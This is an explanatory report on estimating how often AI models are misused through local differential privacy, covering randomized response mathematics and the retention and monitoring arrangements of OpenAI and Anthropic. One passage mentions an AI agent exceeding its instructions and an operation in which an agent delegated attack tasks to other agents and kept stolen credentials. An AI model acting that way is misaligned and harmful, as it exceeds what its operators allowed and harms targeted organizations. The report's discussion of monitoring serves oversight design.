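# Estimating how often AI models are misused without reading prompts: local differential privacy and its cost in accuracy

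## What is being counted, and what local differential privacy promises

Companies that run AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, forbid certain uses, including planning violence and developing weapons. To enforce those rules, they run automated checks on what people type, which many users regard as private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which put them above email and social media posts. Nearly half had still discussed their health with ChatGPT.

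Local differential privacy (LDP) is a way to collect statistics from people who do not want to trust the collector with their data. Each person's device adds random noise to its answer, such as a yes or no, before sending it. No single answer is reliable, but the noise follows known probabilities, so the collector can correct for its average effect across many answers and estimate the overall share of yeses. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed an early version of this idea in 1965. He suggested randomizing answers to embarrassing survey questions, so that an interviewer could learn the rate in the population without learning any respondent's true answer. Google has since used LDP to learn which home pages Chrome users have, and Apple to learn which emoji iPhone users type.

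An AI provider could use the same method to estimate what share of its users or requests trigger a misuse classifier, without collecting the prompts. The estimate would be less accurate as a result, and the loss of accuracy is large when the behavior is rare.

### How a flag arises

A flag is the yes/no output of an automatic classifier, where yes means that a request, conversation or user appears to break a usage rule. The classifier may be a small model trained on examples of permitted and forbidden text, or a large language model told to judge what it reads. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists both kinds, along with blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained staff then review the flagged account or conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss the case, ban the user or investigate further.

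Anthropic has begun to use the model that held the conversation as the classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to request a safety assessment. Claude returns a judgment on whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, a priority score for human review, a note of whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. A yes/no report under LDP would keep only the first of these items.

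On the model Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged. Because classifiers disagree with each other and with human reviewers, this report distinguishes two rates. The flagged rate, written p, is the share of users (or of whatever else the provider counts) whose true flag is yes, where the "true" flag is the classifier's output before noise is added. The misuse rate is the share that actually involve misuse. Noisy reports let the provider estimate only the flagged rate.

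### Why a provider wants a rate

Flags let staff act on individual accounts, but neither flags nor the raw totals that companies publish show how common misuse is. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. An outsider cannot tell from these totals whether the nearly eightfold rise came from more misuse, more accounts, or stricter detection and enforcement. The totals also include bans for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported region. Dividing by the number of accounts would remove the effect of growth, but changes in detection would still affect the comparison.

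OpenAI's figures on police referrals have the same gap. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give the number of users or conversations behind those referrals, or a total for any earlier quarter.

A provider can use a rate to check whether a safeguard works and to compare model versions, even when they served very different amounts of traffic. For example, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of the company's guidelines in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in live traffic, compared with the August 15, 2025 version.

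Regulators want figures too. Anthropic publishes reports on content moderation, enforcement and complaint handling for some features of Claude.ai because the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists British, Australian and Brazilian online safety laws that apply to the company. OpenAI has also promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not said which metrics the report will contain.

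### Requests, conversations and users

"The rate of misuse" can mean the share of requests, conversations or users, and these can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same behavior. If 1,000 users each hold five conversations of ten requests in a week, they make 50,000 requests. If the classifier flags five of those requests, all from one user in one conversation, the flagged share is 0.01% of requests (5 in 50,000), 0.02% of conversations (1 in 5,000) and 0.1% of users (1 in 1,000). If the five requests came from five different users instead, the share of requests would stay at 0.01% but the share of users would rise to 0.5%.

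The order can also turn round. Add a single automated account that sends 10,000 flagged requests, and about 17% of all requests carry a flag while the share of users barely moves. In general, when a user counts as flagged after one flagged request,

share of requests = share of users × (flagged requests per flagged user ÷ requests per average user).

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates, by user and by message, of distress among people using ChatGPT. Measuring distress poses the same problem as measuring misuse, because in both cases an automated system must find something rare in an enormous volume of text.

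| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the psychosis row, the share of users is seven times the share of messages. If OpenAI counted a user after a single flagged message, the average user sent about seven times as many messages in total as the average flagged user sent flagged messages. Both shares are rounded, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 15. The suicide row does not allow this calculation because OpenAI used a broader test for messages than for users. It counted users whose conversations had explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, but it counted messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

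A small percentage of a large user base is still many people. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000. It also repeats a figure of 2.4 million people for the suicide and attachment rows together. OpenAI notes that the same user can show more than one kind of sign, so that sum counts some people twice.

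A conversation can also warrant a flag when none of its messages would on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but worrying after what came earlier, sometimes in a separate conversation. A classifier that reads one message at a time will miss these, so the choice of unit affects what the classifier can detect as well as the denominator of the misuse rate.

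*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate, measured per conversation. It examines 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, which Anthropic dates to one week in December 2025, for the risk of leaving users with distorted beliefs, distorted values or actions at odds with their values. The most common severe form, a risk of distorting the user's picture of reality, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.08%). This figure again measures harm to users rather than rule-breaking, and it isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, which is a share of users.

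### A running example

In this example, an AI provider has 10 million clients. A client is the device, app or customer-run server that computes the flag and sends the report. The provider is also the collector, the party that receives the reports and estimates the rate. Each client sends one report a week, a yes or no on whether the classifier flagged anything on that client during the week. The true answer is yes for 10,000 clients, or 0.1%. That rate is invented, but it falls between OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% and 0.15% of weekly users, so it is a reasonable size for a rare behavior.

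The number of clients can differ from the number of people, because a company's server may stand for thousands of employees and one person may use both a phone and a laptop. Customer-run clients are also plausible. In *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, Kovacs (2026) reports on a system that flags misuse of Claude while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud. It has been in public beta since November 2026.

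### The guarantee

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a randomized procedure: one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. In its central form, a trusted party holds everyone's true data and adds noise only to the published result. Write M for that party's procedure, and D and D′ for two datasets that differ in one person's data. Then M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

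Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The local form moves the noise to the client. Write R for the procedure that turns one client's true value into the report it sends. R satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every two true values x and x′ that a client might hold and every set S of possible reports,

Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R(x′) ∈ S].

The two lines look almost alike, and the difference lies in what goes into the procedure. M takes in the whole dataset, so somebody must hold it. R takes in one client's value, and the collector never has anything but the noisy result. In the running example x can only be yes or no, and so can the report. The inequality then means that a flagged client may be at most e^ε times as likely to send "yes" as an unflagged client, and an unflagged client at most e^ε times as likely to send "no" as a flagged one. (The same two limits hold with the clients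 swapped.)

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strict the privacy guarantee is. At ε = 0, both kinds of client send "yes" equally often, so the reports are perfectly private but useless for estimating misuse. As ε grows, each report is more likely to be true.

ε limits how much a client's report can change an observer's odds of a true flag. Suppose the observer puts those odds at 1 to 999 before seeing the report, which is the 0.1% of the running example. By Bayes' rule, seeing the report multiplies the odds by the probability that a flagged client would send it, divided by the probability that an unflagged client would. LDP keeps this ratio between e^−ε and e^ε, regardless of the observer's prior knowledge or computing power.

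| ε | Largest factor by which one report can raise the odds | Highest probability of a true flag after one report, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 75% |

At ε = 0.1, in the high-privacy range where ε is well below 1, a report can shift the odds by about 10%, so an employee of the provider who looked up one client's "yes" would learn almost nothing. At ε = 1, the odds can rise by a factor of 2.7, but the starting odds are so low that the client is still almost certainly unflagged. At ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000, and after the same "yes" the client is more likely than not to be flagged. The inequality still holds at ε = 8, so a provider could truthfully advertise local differential privacy while giving its users very little privacy.

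At any ε, the guarantee covers only the content of a single report. It does not hide that the client took part or the network address the report came from. Several reports from the same client can together shift the odds further than one report can.

### Estimates and their errors

An estimate is a number calculated from data to approximate a true value that nobody can observe directly. It can go wrong in two ways, both of which can occur even without privacy noise. Suppose the collector picks 100,000 of the 10 million clients at random and sees their true flags. It should find about 100 yeses, but the count will vary by chance, perhaps 91 in one sample and 108 in another.

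If the collector repeated the draw many times, the estimates would scatter around some average. Bias is the distance between that average and the truth. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. For an unbiased estimate, the standard error is the typical distance from the truth. For a simple random sample of n clients, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.01 percentage points here. About 95% of estimates would fall within two standard errors of their average, here between 0.08% and 0.12%.

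Quadrupling the number of clients halves the standard error, but if the sample leaves out the customers most likely to trigger the classifier, the estimate will be too low on average at any sample size. Anthropic's reported rate of 1 in 1,300 corresponds to about 1,150 conversations. If those were independent of one another, the standard error would be only about 3% of the estimate. Any serious doubt about that rate has to be about how well the classifier judged the conversations.

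For a rare behavior, the standard error has to be judged relative to p. A standard error of 0.1 percentage points would be excellent in an election poll, but in the running example it is as large as the rate itself, so the collector could not tell 10,000 flagged clients from none.

LDP adds its own noise to this scatter, in an amount the collector can calculate in advance. This calculation supports a conclusion about misuse only if four assumptions hold. The flags must be accurate, or the collector will have a good estimate of the flag rate instead of the misuse rate. The rate must stay steady over the period the pooled reports cover. The reports must be independent, which they are not if, for example, one criminal group runs thousands of accounts that start and stop together. Finally, each client must honestly run the classifier, add the noise as instructed and send the result. The collector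 cannot check that clients do this by inspecting individual reports, because the noise that protects honest clients also hides dishonest reports.

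## When a provider needs noisy reports from clients at all

Noise added on the client is useful only if the collector does not already know the answer. For most AI services today, the collector does know it, or could find it out. The argument against using LDP for misuse flags has three premises and a conclusion:

1. LDP protects people from the party that collects their reports.
2. When a provider hosts the model, that party is the provider, which already has the prompts in readable form.
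3. Anyone with the prompts can run the classifier and get the true flags.
4. So the client's noise hides nothing from the provider and only makes the estimate worse.

The reason to add noise on the client is distrust of the collector. The noise limits what a report reveals to anyone who reads it, including a thief who steals the provider's database, but a trusted collector can protect people from thieves with less loss of accuracy.

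The second premise describes ordinary chatbots well. Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the provider, but the provider's servers have to decrypt it to run the model, and providers usually keep a copy. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days on its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models. Those logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. In the running example, a provider with such logs could count the 10,000 flagged clients directly. If it wanted to publish the figure without exposing anyone, it could use central differential privacy, which loses far less accuracy than adding noise to 10 million separate reports.

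So the objection holds for ordinary hosted services. The exceptions are services where the provider never receives the prompts or does not keep them, and surveys where someone other than the provider collects the reports.

### Models on the user's own hardware

The second premise fails most clearly when the model runs on the user's phone or laptop, or on a company's own servers. The model's developer then learns nothing about how people use it unless the software sends data back. An app could include a classifier, compute the flag on the device and send a noisy yes or no. This is close to what Google and Apple did with home pages and emoji.

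Client reporting only works if the developer controls some software on the device. A person who downloads a model's weights and runs them with somebody else's program has no reason to install a reporting tool. Even in the developer's app, a user who controls the machine can remove the classifier or change its output, and people who plan misuse have the strongest motive to do so.

### Hosted models that keep nothing

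Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after answering the request. Providers offer it mainly to businesses with strict confidentiality duties, such as banks and hospitals.

The objection still applies under ZDR. The provider stores no prompts, but its servers must process each one to answer it, and a classifier can run at that moment. The provider can then delete the text and keep the flag. Anthropic retains classifier results from ZDR customers to enforce its usage policy, so it can count those customers' flags exactly, and noisy reports would add nothing.

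ZDR protects the text from people who might want it later, including courts. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes how a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it never had their data. A stored list of exact flags has no such protection, even if it contains no prompts.

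A provider might also decide not to run the classifier. Mistral's terms, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* quotes for comparison, exempt customers who have activated ZDR from abuse monitoring on the API. Such a provider may have no flags to count, but if it wanted a misuse rate, running a classifier and keeping a running total would be easier than asking customers to build a reporting system. Noisy reports would make sense only if customers objected to the provider classifying their prompts as well as storing them.

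### The 2026 dispute over retention

A classifier that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it will miss misuse spread over many requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned cyberattack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through.

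OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the problem, but in 2026 they publicly disagreed about whether the provider had to hold the text to solve it.

Anthropic acted first. When it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, it began requiring 30 days of retention for what it calls Covered Models, those capable enough that misuse would be unusually dangerous. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of November, including the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rule mattered most to businesses that had ZDR, since Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans.

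Some of those businesses objected. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for catching attacks that span multiple requests.

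OpenAI did not follow Anthropic, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which looks for patterns across related requests but does not let OpenAI's employees access the text. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. The result was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the system mentioned earlier that keeps the text in the customer's own cloud.

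Both systems are now more than announcements. Anthropic opened the EFS beta to eligible customers on November 23, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. OpenAI has published a white paper on PSP, and its developer documentation tells customers what they must set up to use it. The arrangements now on offer differ in who holds the text and who may read it:

| Arrangement | Where the text sits | Who can read it | What the provider's staff can learn from a flag |
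|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that supplies Claude | Automated systems, and a few approved reviewers | The text, through a logged review |
| Anthropic, EFS with every option on | In the customer's own cloud storage | Automated systems, and the customer's staff | What the customer reports back, without the text |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | In storage the customer controls | Automated systems, and the customer's staff | Category and severity |
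| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | On OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | Automated systems, and OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it | Category and severity |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI | Automated systems, and OpenAI's staff if a classifier flags the text | The text |

Under EFS, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the customer's traffic. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the software looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, and for stolen credentials. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". The case contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The customer's security team collects the case, reads the matching transcripts in its own storage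 and reports back to Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own Claude service, the cloud company runs the monitoring.

With PSP, OpenAI itself receives the category and severity of an alert and uses them to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI, for example to appeal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this arrangement.

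Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic deletes the text on schedule unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Flagged text can stay for up to two years. Anthropic's *API and data retention* applies that exception to ZDR arrangements too, but the passage does not explain how this would work when the customer holds the only copy. Under EFS, customer storage, customer encryption keys and fully automated review are separate choices, so a customer who wants to rule out review by Anthropic's staff has to select fully automated review.

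OpenAI also makes exceptions to ZDR. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even under ZDR it keeps images that a classifier flags as such for manual review. In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and particular customers, with advance written notice. It then moves the customer to Private Retention, or to Safety Retention where it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. The two companies therefore differ less than they appeared to in August. OpenAI's default is more private, but both have kept a way for their staff to read a business customer's flagged text.

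Neither system extends ZDR to people with ordinary consumer subscriptions, so the objection to LDP applies to them in full.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes what a company's employees can see from what its systems can see, and this is the distinction that matters for business customers. EFS and PSP restrict the employees, but software that the provider designed still reads every prompt and computes an exact flag. Under LDP, even the collector's software cannot determine the true flag. Customers who trust the monitoring software gain little from that extra protection, and those who distrust it would have to keep their prompts away from it as well.

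### Protected hardware

Customers could have better reason to trust the software if they could check what it does. Some providers now run models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to see into. Miller (2026) explains the steps in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. The hardware signs a certificate showing which code is running. The user's software checks the certificate, then sends the prompt encrypted so that only the code inside the environment can decrypt it. Auditors can compare the certificate with the published source code.

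OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing this approach. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they offer stronger guarantees than a written policy and make routine human access unnecessary. Tetali also lists unresolved problems, including appeals and software updates.

Here the code can read prompts that the provider's staff cannot, so it can also count the flags exactly and release only a total. As long as the hardware and software work as intended, clients don't need to add noise to their reports.

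Using LDP to add noise to the flags would give little protection if a protected environment failed and exposed the prompts, because an attacker who can read the prompts doesn't need the flags. Several failures occurred in November 2026. At NEAR AI, an attacker used a flaw in the company's proxy software to reach a control route that had no password, then ran malicious code inside the protected environment. At Phala, another provider, a breached server turned out to be running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

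Noise would help if the flag went to a different place from the prompt. Suppose an app runs the classifier on the user's phone, sends the prompt to protected hardware and sends the flag to the provider's ordinary servers. The hardware would then protect the prompt, and LDP would protect the flag.

### Reports to a regulator

The objection also assumes that the provider is the collector. Suppose a regulator wants to know how common flagged use is across thousands of apps built on various companies' models. The app developers may have the prompts, but the regulator does not, and users and developers may not want it to have a list of who was flagged.

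If users trust the developers, each developer can count its own flagged users and add noise to the total. If they don't, each user's device has to add noise to its own report, and the developer must never see the true flag. Hosted chatbots and apps that send every prompt to the developer's server fail this condition, because the developer can work out the flag from the prompts.

A developer might also want to protect itself. The regulator could ask each developer whether its classifier flagged anything serious this month, and a small company might hesitate to say yes if it expected an investigation to follow. With LDP, it could send a noisy answer that wouldn't prove whether it had a flag. Here the developer is the client, and p is the share of developers whose classifiers flagged something serious.

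This is difficult because there are far fewer developers than users. Suppose 10 of 10,000 developers have a true flag, the same 0.1% as in the running example. At ε = 1, a standard method has each developer send its true answer about 73% of the time and the opposite answer about 27% of the time. The regulator would receive roughly 2,700 yes answers even if nobody had a flag, and chance would typically move that total by about 44. The 10 flagged developers would raise the total by about 5. The regulator could detect a problem that affected a tenth of developers, but not one that affected a thousandth.

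The same arithmetic would apply if Anthropic asked each EFS customer for a noisy yes or no. LDP works best with very large numbers of clients, but the customers with the strongest claim to it are organizations, and there are comparatively few of them.

### Measuring a rate and acting on a case

An EFS or PSP alert concerns a particular customer, so somebody can open the transcripts, cancel a stolen password, stop an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions or close an account. Pogorelec mentions an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted about 50 organizations. In it, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. One such operation can do more damage than thousands of minor violations, yet it might add only a handful of flagged clients to the 10,000 in the running example, too few to stand out in any weekly rate.

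An LDP report cannot support that kind of action. In the running example at ε = 1, a client that sends "yes" is still almost certainly unflagged, so a provider that suspended everyone who sent "yes" would mostly suspend clients its own classifier had not flagged. At ε = 8, a "yes" can be strong enough evidence to justify an investigation, but then the report no longer hides the client's flag. No choice of ε lets a provider identify offenders while keeping their flags hidden, because identifying an offender means learning that client's flag.

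A provider uses a misuse rate to compare safeguards and models. It can also compare them using exact alerts, which have no privacy noise, if it can count the alerts and they cover everyone it wants to measure. Alerts from EFS or PSP come only from eligible businesses, and Anthropic aims its monitoring at serious misuse, so their total would be a poor guide to how often people in general break the rules.

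As of December 2026, no AI provider appears to have publicly documented using LDP to count misuse flags. This is likely because providers want to enforce their rules, which requires knowing whom a flag concerns. Once they have exact flags for enforcement, they can count them to get the rate.

LDP would suit a provider that has given up enforcement over some group of clients, or left it to someone else, but still wants to know how common flagged use is among them. EFS comes close to this, because the customer's own staff investigate each case. The customer could keep the case itself and send Anthropic only a noisy yes or no. Anthropic then couldn't tell which customers had a problem, and it has shown no sign of accepting that. Its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, including traffic under the temporary ZDR it offers eligible customers until EFS is ready for them. LDP better fits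 an app that runs a model entirely on people's phones, since the developer could have millions of clients without receiving any of their prompts.

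## How the rate is recovered from noisy reports

Recovering the flagged rate from millions of noisy reports takes one subtraction and one division. Stanley Warner worked out this arithmetic for survey interviews decades before anyone defined differential privacy.

### Warner's spinner

Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) uses a spinner to randomize answers. Suppose Group A is tax evaders and Group B is everyone else. The interviewer gives the interviewee a spinner that lands on A with a known probability, such as 70%, and on B otherwise. The interviewee spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it landed on their own group. A "yes" may come from an evader whose spinner landed on A or from a non-evader whose spinner landed on B, and the interviewer cannot tell which.

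Warner also described an equivalent version, the one software uses. In it, the spinner points to "true" or "false", and the interviewee makes a true or false statement accordingly.

The spinner makes the estimate less precise, but Warner expected it to make people more honest. In one of his examples, 60% of the population belongs to Group A, and one in ten of them denies it when asked directly. A direct survey then comes out 6 percentage points too low on average, however many people it covers. With 1,000 interviewees and a 70% spinner, the randomized survey has 40% of the direct survey's mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias), provided everyone follows the spinner honestly. A 60% spinner adds so much noise that the direct survey has the smaller error, even with the false answers.

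An AI provider might see a similar gain if people who would switch off exact reporting left noisy reporting on, but the survey evidence is not very encouraging. In *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response*, Holohan, Leith and Mason (2016) note that researchers remain divided over whether randomised response works better than direct questions, and that the public does not trust it much.

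### The procedure

For weekly misuse flags, randomized response has five steps:

1. The client runs the classifier during the week and records its true flag, yes or no.
2. The client draws a random number. With probability θ = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) it keeps the true flag, and otherwise it reverses it.
3. The client sends the result, which is a single bit.
4. The collector counts the yes reports and divides by the number of reports, n, to get the observed share of yeses, ŝ.
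5. The collector calculates the estimate p̂ = (ŝ − (1 − θ)) / (2θ − 1).

At ε = 1, θ is about 73.1%. Warner's 70% spinner corresponds to an ε of about 0.85.

To check that this satisfies ε-LDP, compare the two kinds of client. A flagged client sends "yes" with probability θ and an unflagged client with probability 1 − θ. The ratio is

θ / (1 − θ) = [e^ε/(1 + e^ε)] ÷ [1/(1 + e^ε)] = e^ε.

A report of "no" is likewise e^ε times as likely when the true answer is "no" as when it is "yes". Both ratios equal the limit, so the client reports as accurately as the guarantee allows.

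The client has to be able to reverse the flag in both directions. In a simpler coin-flip version of the survey method, people answer truthfully on heads and say "yes" on tails. This protects the people who say "yes", but it fails ε-LDP at every ε because people with the sensitive trait never say "no", so a "no" proves that the person doesn't have it.

### Why the formula works

Yes reports come from two sources. Flagged clients make up a share p of the total and send "yes" with probability θ. Unflagged clients make up 1 − p and send "yes" with probability 1 − θ. The expected share of yeses is therefore

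s = pθ + (1 − p)(1 − θ) = (1 − θ) + p(2θ − 1).

The first term, 1 − θ, is the share of yeses the collector would expect if nobody had a flag. The second term is proportional to p. Subtracting the first term from s and dividing by 2θ − 1 gives p, and step 5 does the same with the observed share ŝ. Since ŝ equals s on average, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals p on average.

Its variance follows in three moves. A single report is a yes/no outcome with probability s, so its variance is s(1 − s). If the reports are independent, the average of n of them has variance s(1 − s)/n. Subtracting a constant changes nothing, and dividing by 2θ − 1 divides the variance by (2θ − 1)²:

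Var(p̂) = s(1 − s) / [n(2θ − 1)²].

Substituting the expression for s and multiplying out gives s(1 − s) = θ(1 − θ) + p(1 − p)(2θ − 1)². The variance then splits into two parts:

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n + e^ε/[(e^ε − 1)²n].

The first part is the ordinary sampling variance. The second comes from the privacy noise and does not depend on p, so it is the same size whether one client in a thousand is flagged or half of them are.

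In the running example, all 10 million clients report. If the collector only wants to know how many of them had a flag that week, there is no sampling, so the first part of the variance, the sampling variance, is zero. It applies if the collector treats the clients as a sample from a larger population, or the week as one draw from an underlying rate. Including it makes little difference at ε = 1, because the noise variance is about 920 times as large.

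### One week at ε = 1

If no client had a flag, the collector would expect 2,689,414 yeses from 10 million reports. Each flagged client adds 2θ − 1, or 0.462, to the expected count, so 10,000 flagged clients raise it by 4,621, to 2,694,035. Chance typically moves the count by about 1,400 in either direction.

Take an invented but typical week in which 7,342 of the 10,000 flagged clients send "yes", and so do 2,687,861 of the 9,990,000 unflagged ones. The collector sees only the total, and works as follows:

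| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Yes reports received | 2,695,203 |
| Observed share, ŝ | 26.9520% |
| Subtract 1 − θ, or 26.8941% | 0.0579% |
| Divide by 2θ − 1, or 0.4621 | 0.125% |
| Standard error | 0.030 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.066% to 0.185% |

The estimate is 12,500 flagged clients, with an interval from about 6,600 to 18,500, which contains the true figure of 10,000. The collector can be confident that some clients had flags but cannot tell whether the rate is closer to 0.07% or 0.18%.

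The collector can calculate the standard error without knowing p by using the observed ŝ in place of s in the variance formula. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which assumes the estimates are normally distributed. Holohan and colleagues point out that the normal distribution is exact only in the limit of infinitely many reports. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, would require about 4.5 standard errors, or 0.14 percentage points, each way. With 10 million independent reports, the normal distribution fits well enough that this wider interval isn't needed.

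### Why no other yes/no method does better

Even when flags are rare, having unflagged clients send fewer false yeses can make the estimate less accurate. At ε = 1, LDP allows flagged clients to send "yes" with probability 27.2% and unflagged clients with probability 10%. This cuts the false yeses from 2.7 million to 1 million, but flagged clients also send "yes" much less often. Once the estimate is corrected for these probabilities, its standard error rises from 0.030 to 0.055 percentage points.

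This lopsided method produces the same reports as running randomized response and then changing each "yes" to "no" with probability 63%. The second step doesn't use the true flag, so it can only remove information. If that step were useful, the collector could apply it after receiving the randomized-response reports.

Every ε-LDP method with yes/no reports has this structure. Suppose a client that has run randomized response then sends "yes" with probability u if the result was yes, and with probability v if it was no. To reproduce a given a and b, it needs

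u = [θa − (1 − θ)b] / (2θ − 1) and v = [θb − (1 − θ)a] / (2θ − 1).

Such a client can exist only if u and v both lie between 0 and 1. The condition v ≥ 0 holds exactly when a ≤ e^ε b, and u ≤ 1 holds exactly when 1 − b ≤ e^ε(1 − a). The other two conditions, u ≥ 0 and v ≤ 1, are the same inequalities with a and b swapped. These four inequalities together are the definition of ε-LDP for a yes/no value, so any method that satisfies it is randomized response followed by further scrambling.

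Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, proved this for yes/no flags even when the report can take any number of values. They considered an observer who guesses the true flag from the report and can make a false alarm or a miss. LDP limits how low the two error rates can be together, and randomized response reaches that limit at every trade-off between them. A 1953 theorem by David Blackwell then implies that scrambling the output of randomized response can reproduce any other ε-LDP method.

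*Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage, 2016) shows that, for a yes/no value, randomized response has the smallest worst-case expected error at every ε, whichever measure of error the collector prefers. Holohan and colleagues showed that it also has lower variance than any other method with yes/no reports, for any true rate strictly between 0 and 1. A provider therefore gains nothing by tailoring the noise to a guess about p.

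The comparison covers only methods in which each client adds its own noise without outside help, and it doesn't extend to reports with more than two categories. If clients reported one of ten kinds of harm at ε = 1, the natural extension of randomized response would send the true category only 23% of the time. Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage found that this extension does well when ε is large and poorly when it is small. RAPPOR, the method Google built for Chrome, has the opposite pattern.

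### Reporting a number instead of a flag

A yes/no flag doesn't distinguish a client with one flagged request from a client with hundreds. Each client could instead report x, the share of its requests that the classifier flagged, as a number between 0 and 1. The average of x gives every client equal weight, however many requests it made. To estimate the share of all requests that were flagged, clients would report their number of flagged requests, capped at some maximum, and the collector would divide the estimated total by the total number of requests.

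The best-known way to hide a number is to add Laplace noise, which is positive or negative with equal probability and has density (ε/2)e^(−ε|z|) at z. Two true values between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so switching from one to the other changes the density of any given report by at most a factor of e^ε, which satisfies ε-LDP. The collector averages the n reports, and the noise adds 2/(ε²n) to the variance of the average. Individual reports can fall well outside the range 0 to 1, so at ε = 1 a client with no flagged requests might send −0.8 or 2.1.

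Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin (2017), in *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately*, describe a method that needs only one bit. They developed it at Microsoft, which used it to collect app usage statistics from millions of Windows devices. For a value x between 0 and m, the client sends 1 with probability

1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/m) × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1),

and otherwise 0. Writing b_i for the bit from client i, the collector estimates the mean as

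(m/n) × Σ [b_i(e^ε + 1) − 1]/(e^ε − 1).

With m = 1, a client can get the same result by rounding x to 1 with probability x and to 0 otherwise, then applying randomized response. The rounding adds variance, so the noise variance per report is e^ε/(e^ε − 1)² + x(1 − x). It is lowest when x is 0 or 1 and highest when x is one half.

| ε | One-bit method, x = 0 or 1 | One-bit method, x = 0.5 | Laplace noise, any x |
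|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.92 | 4.17 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
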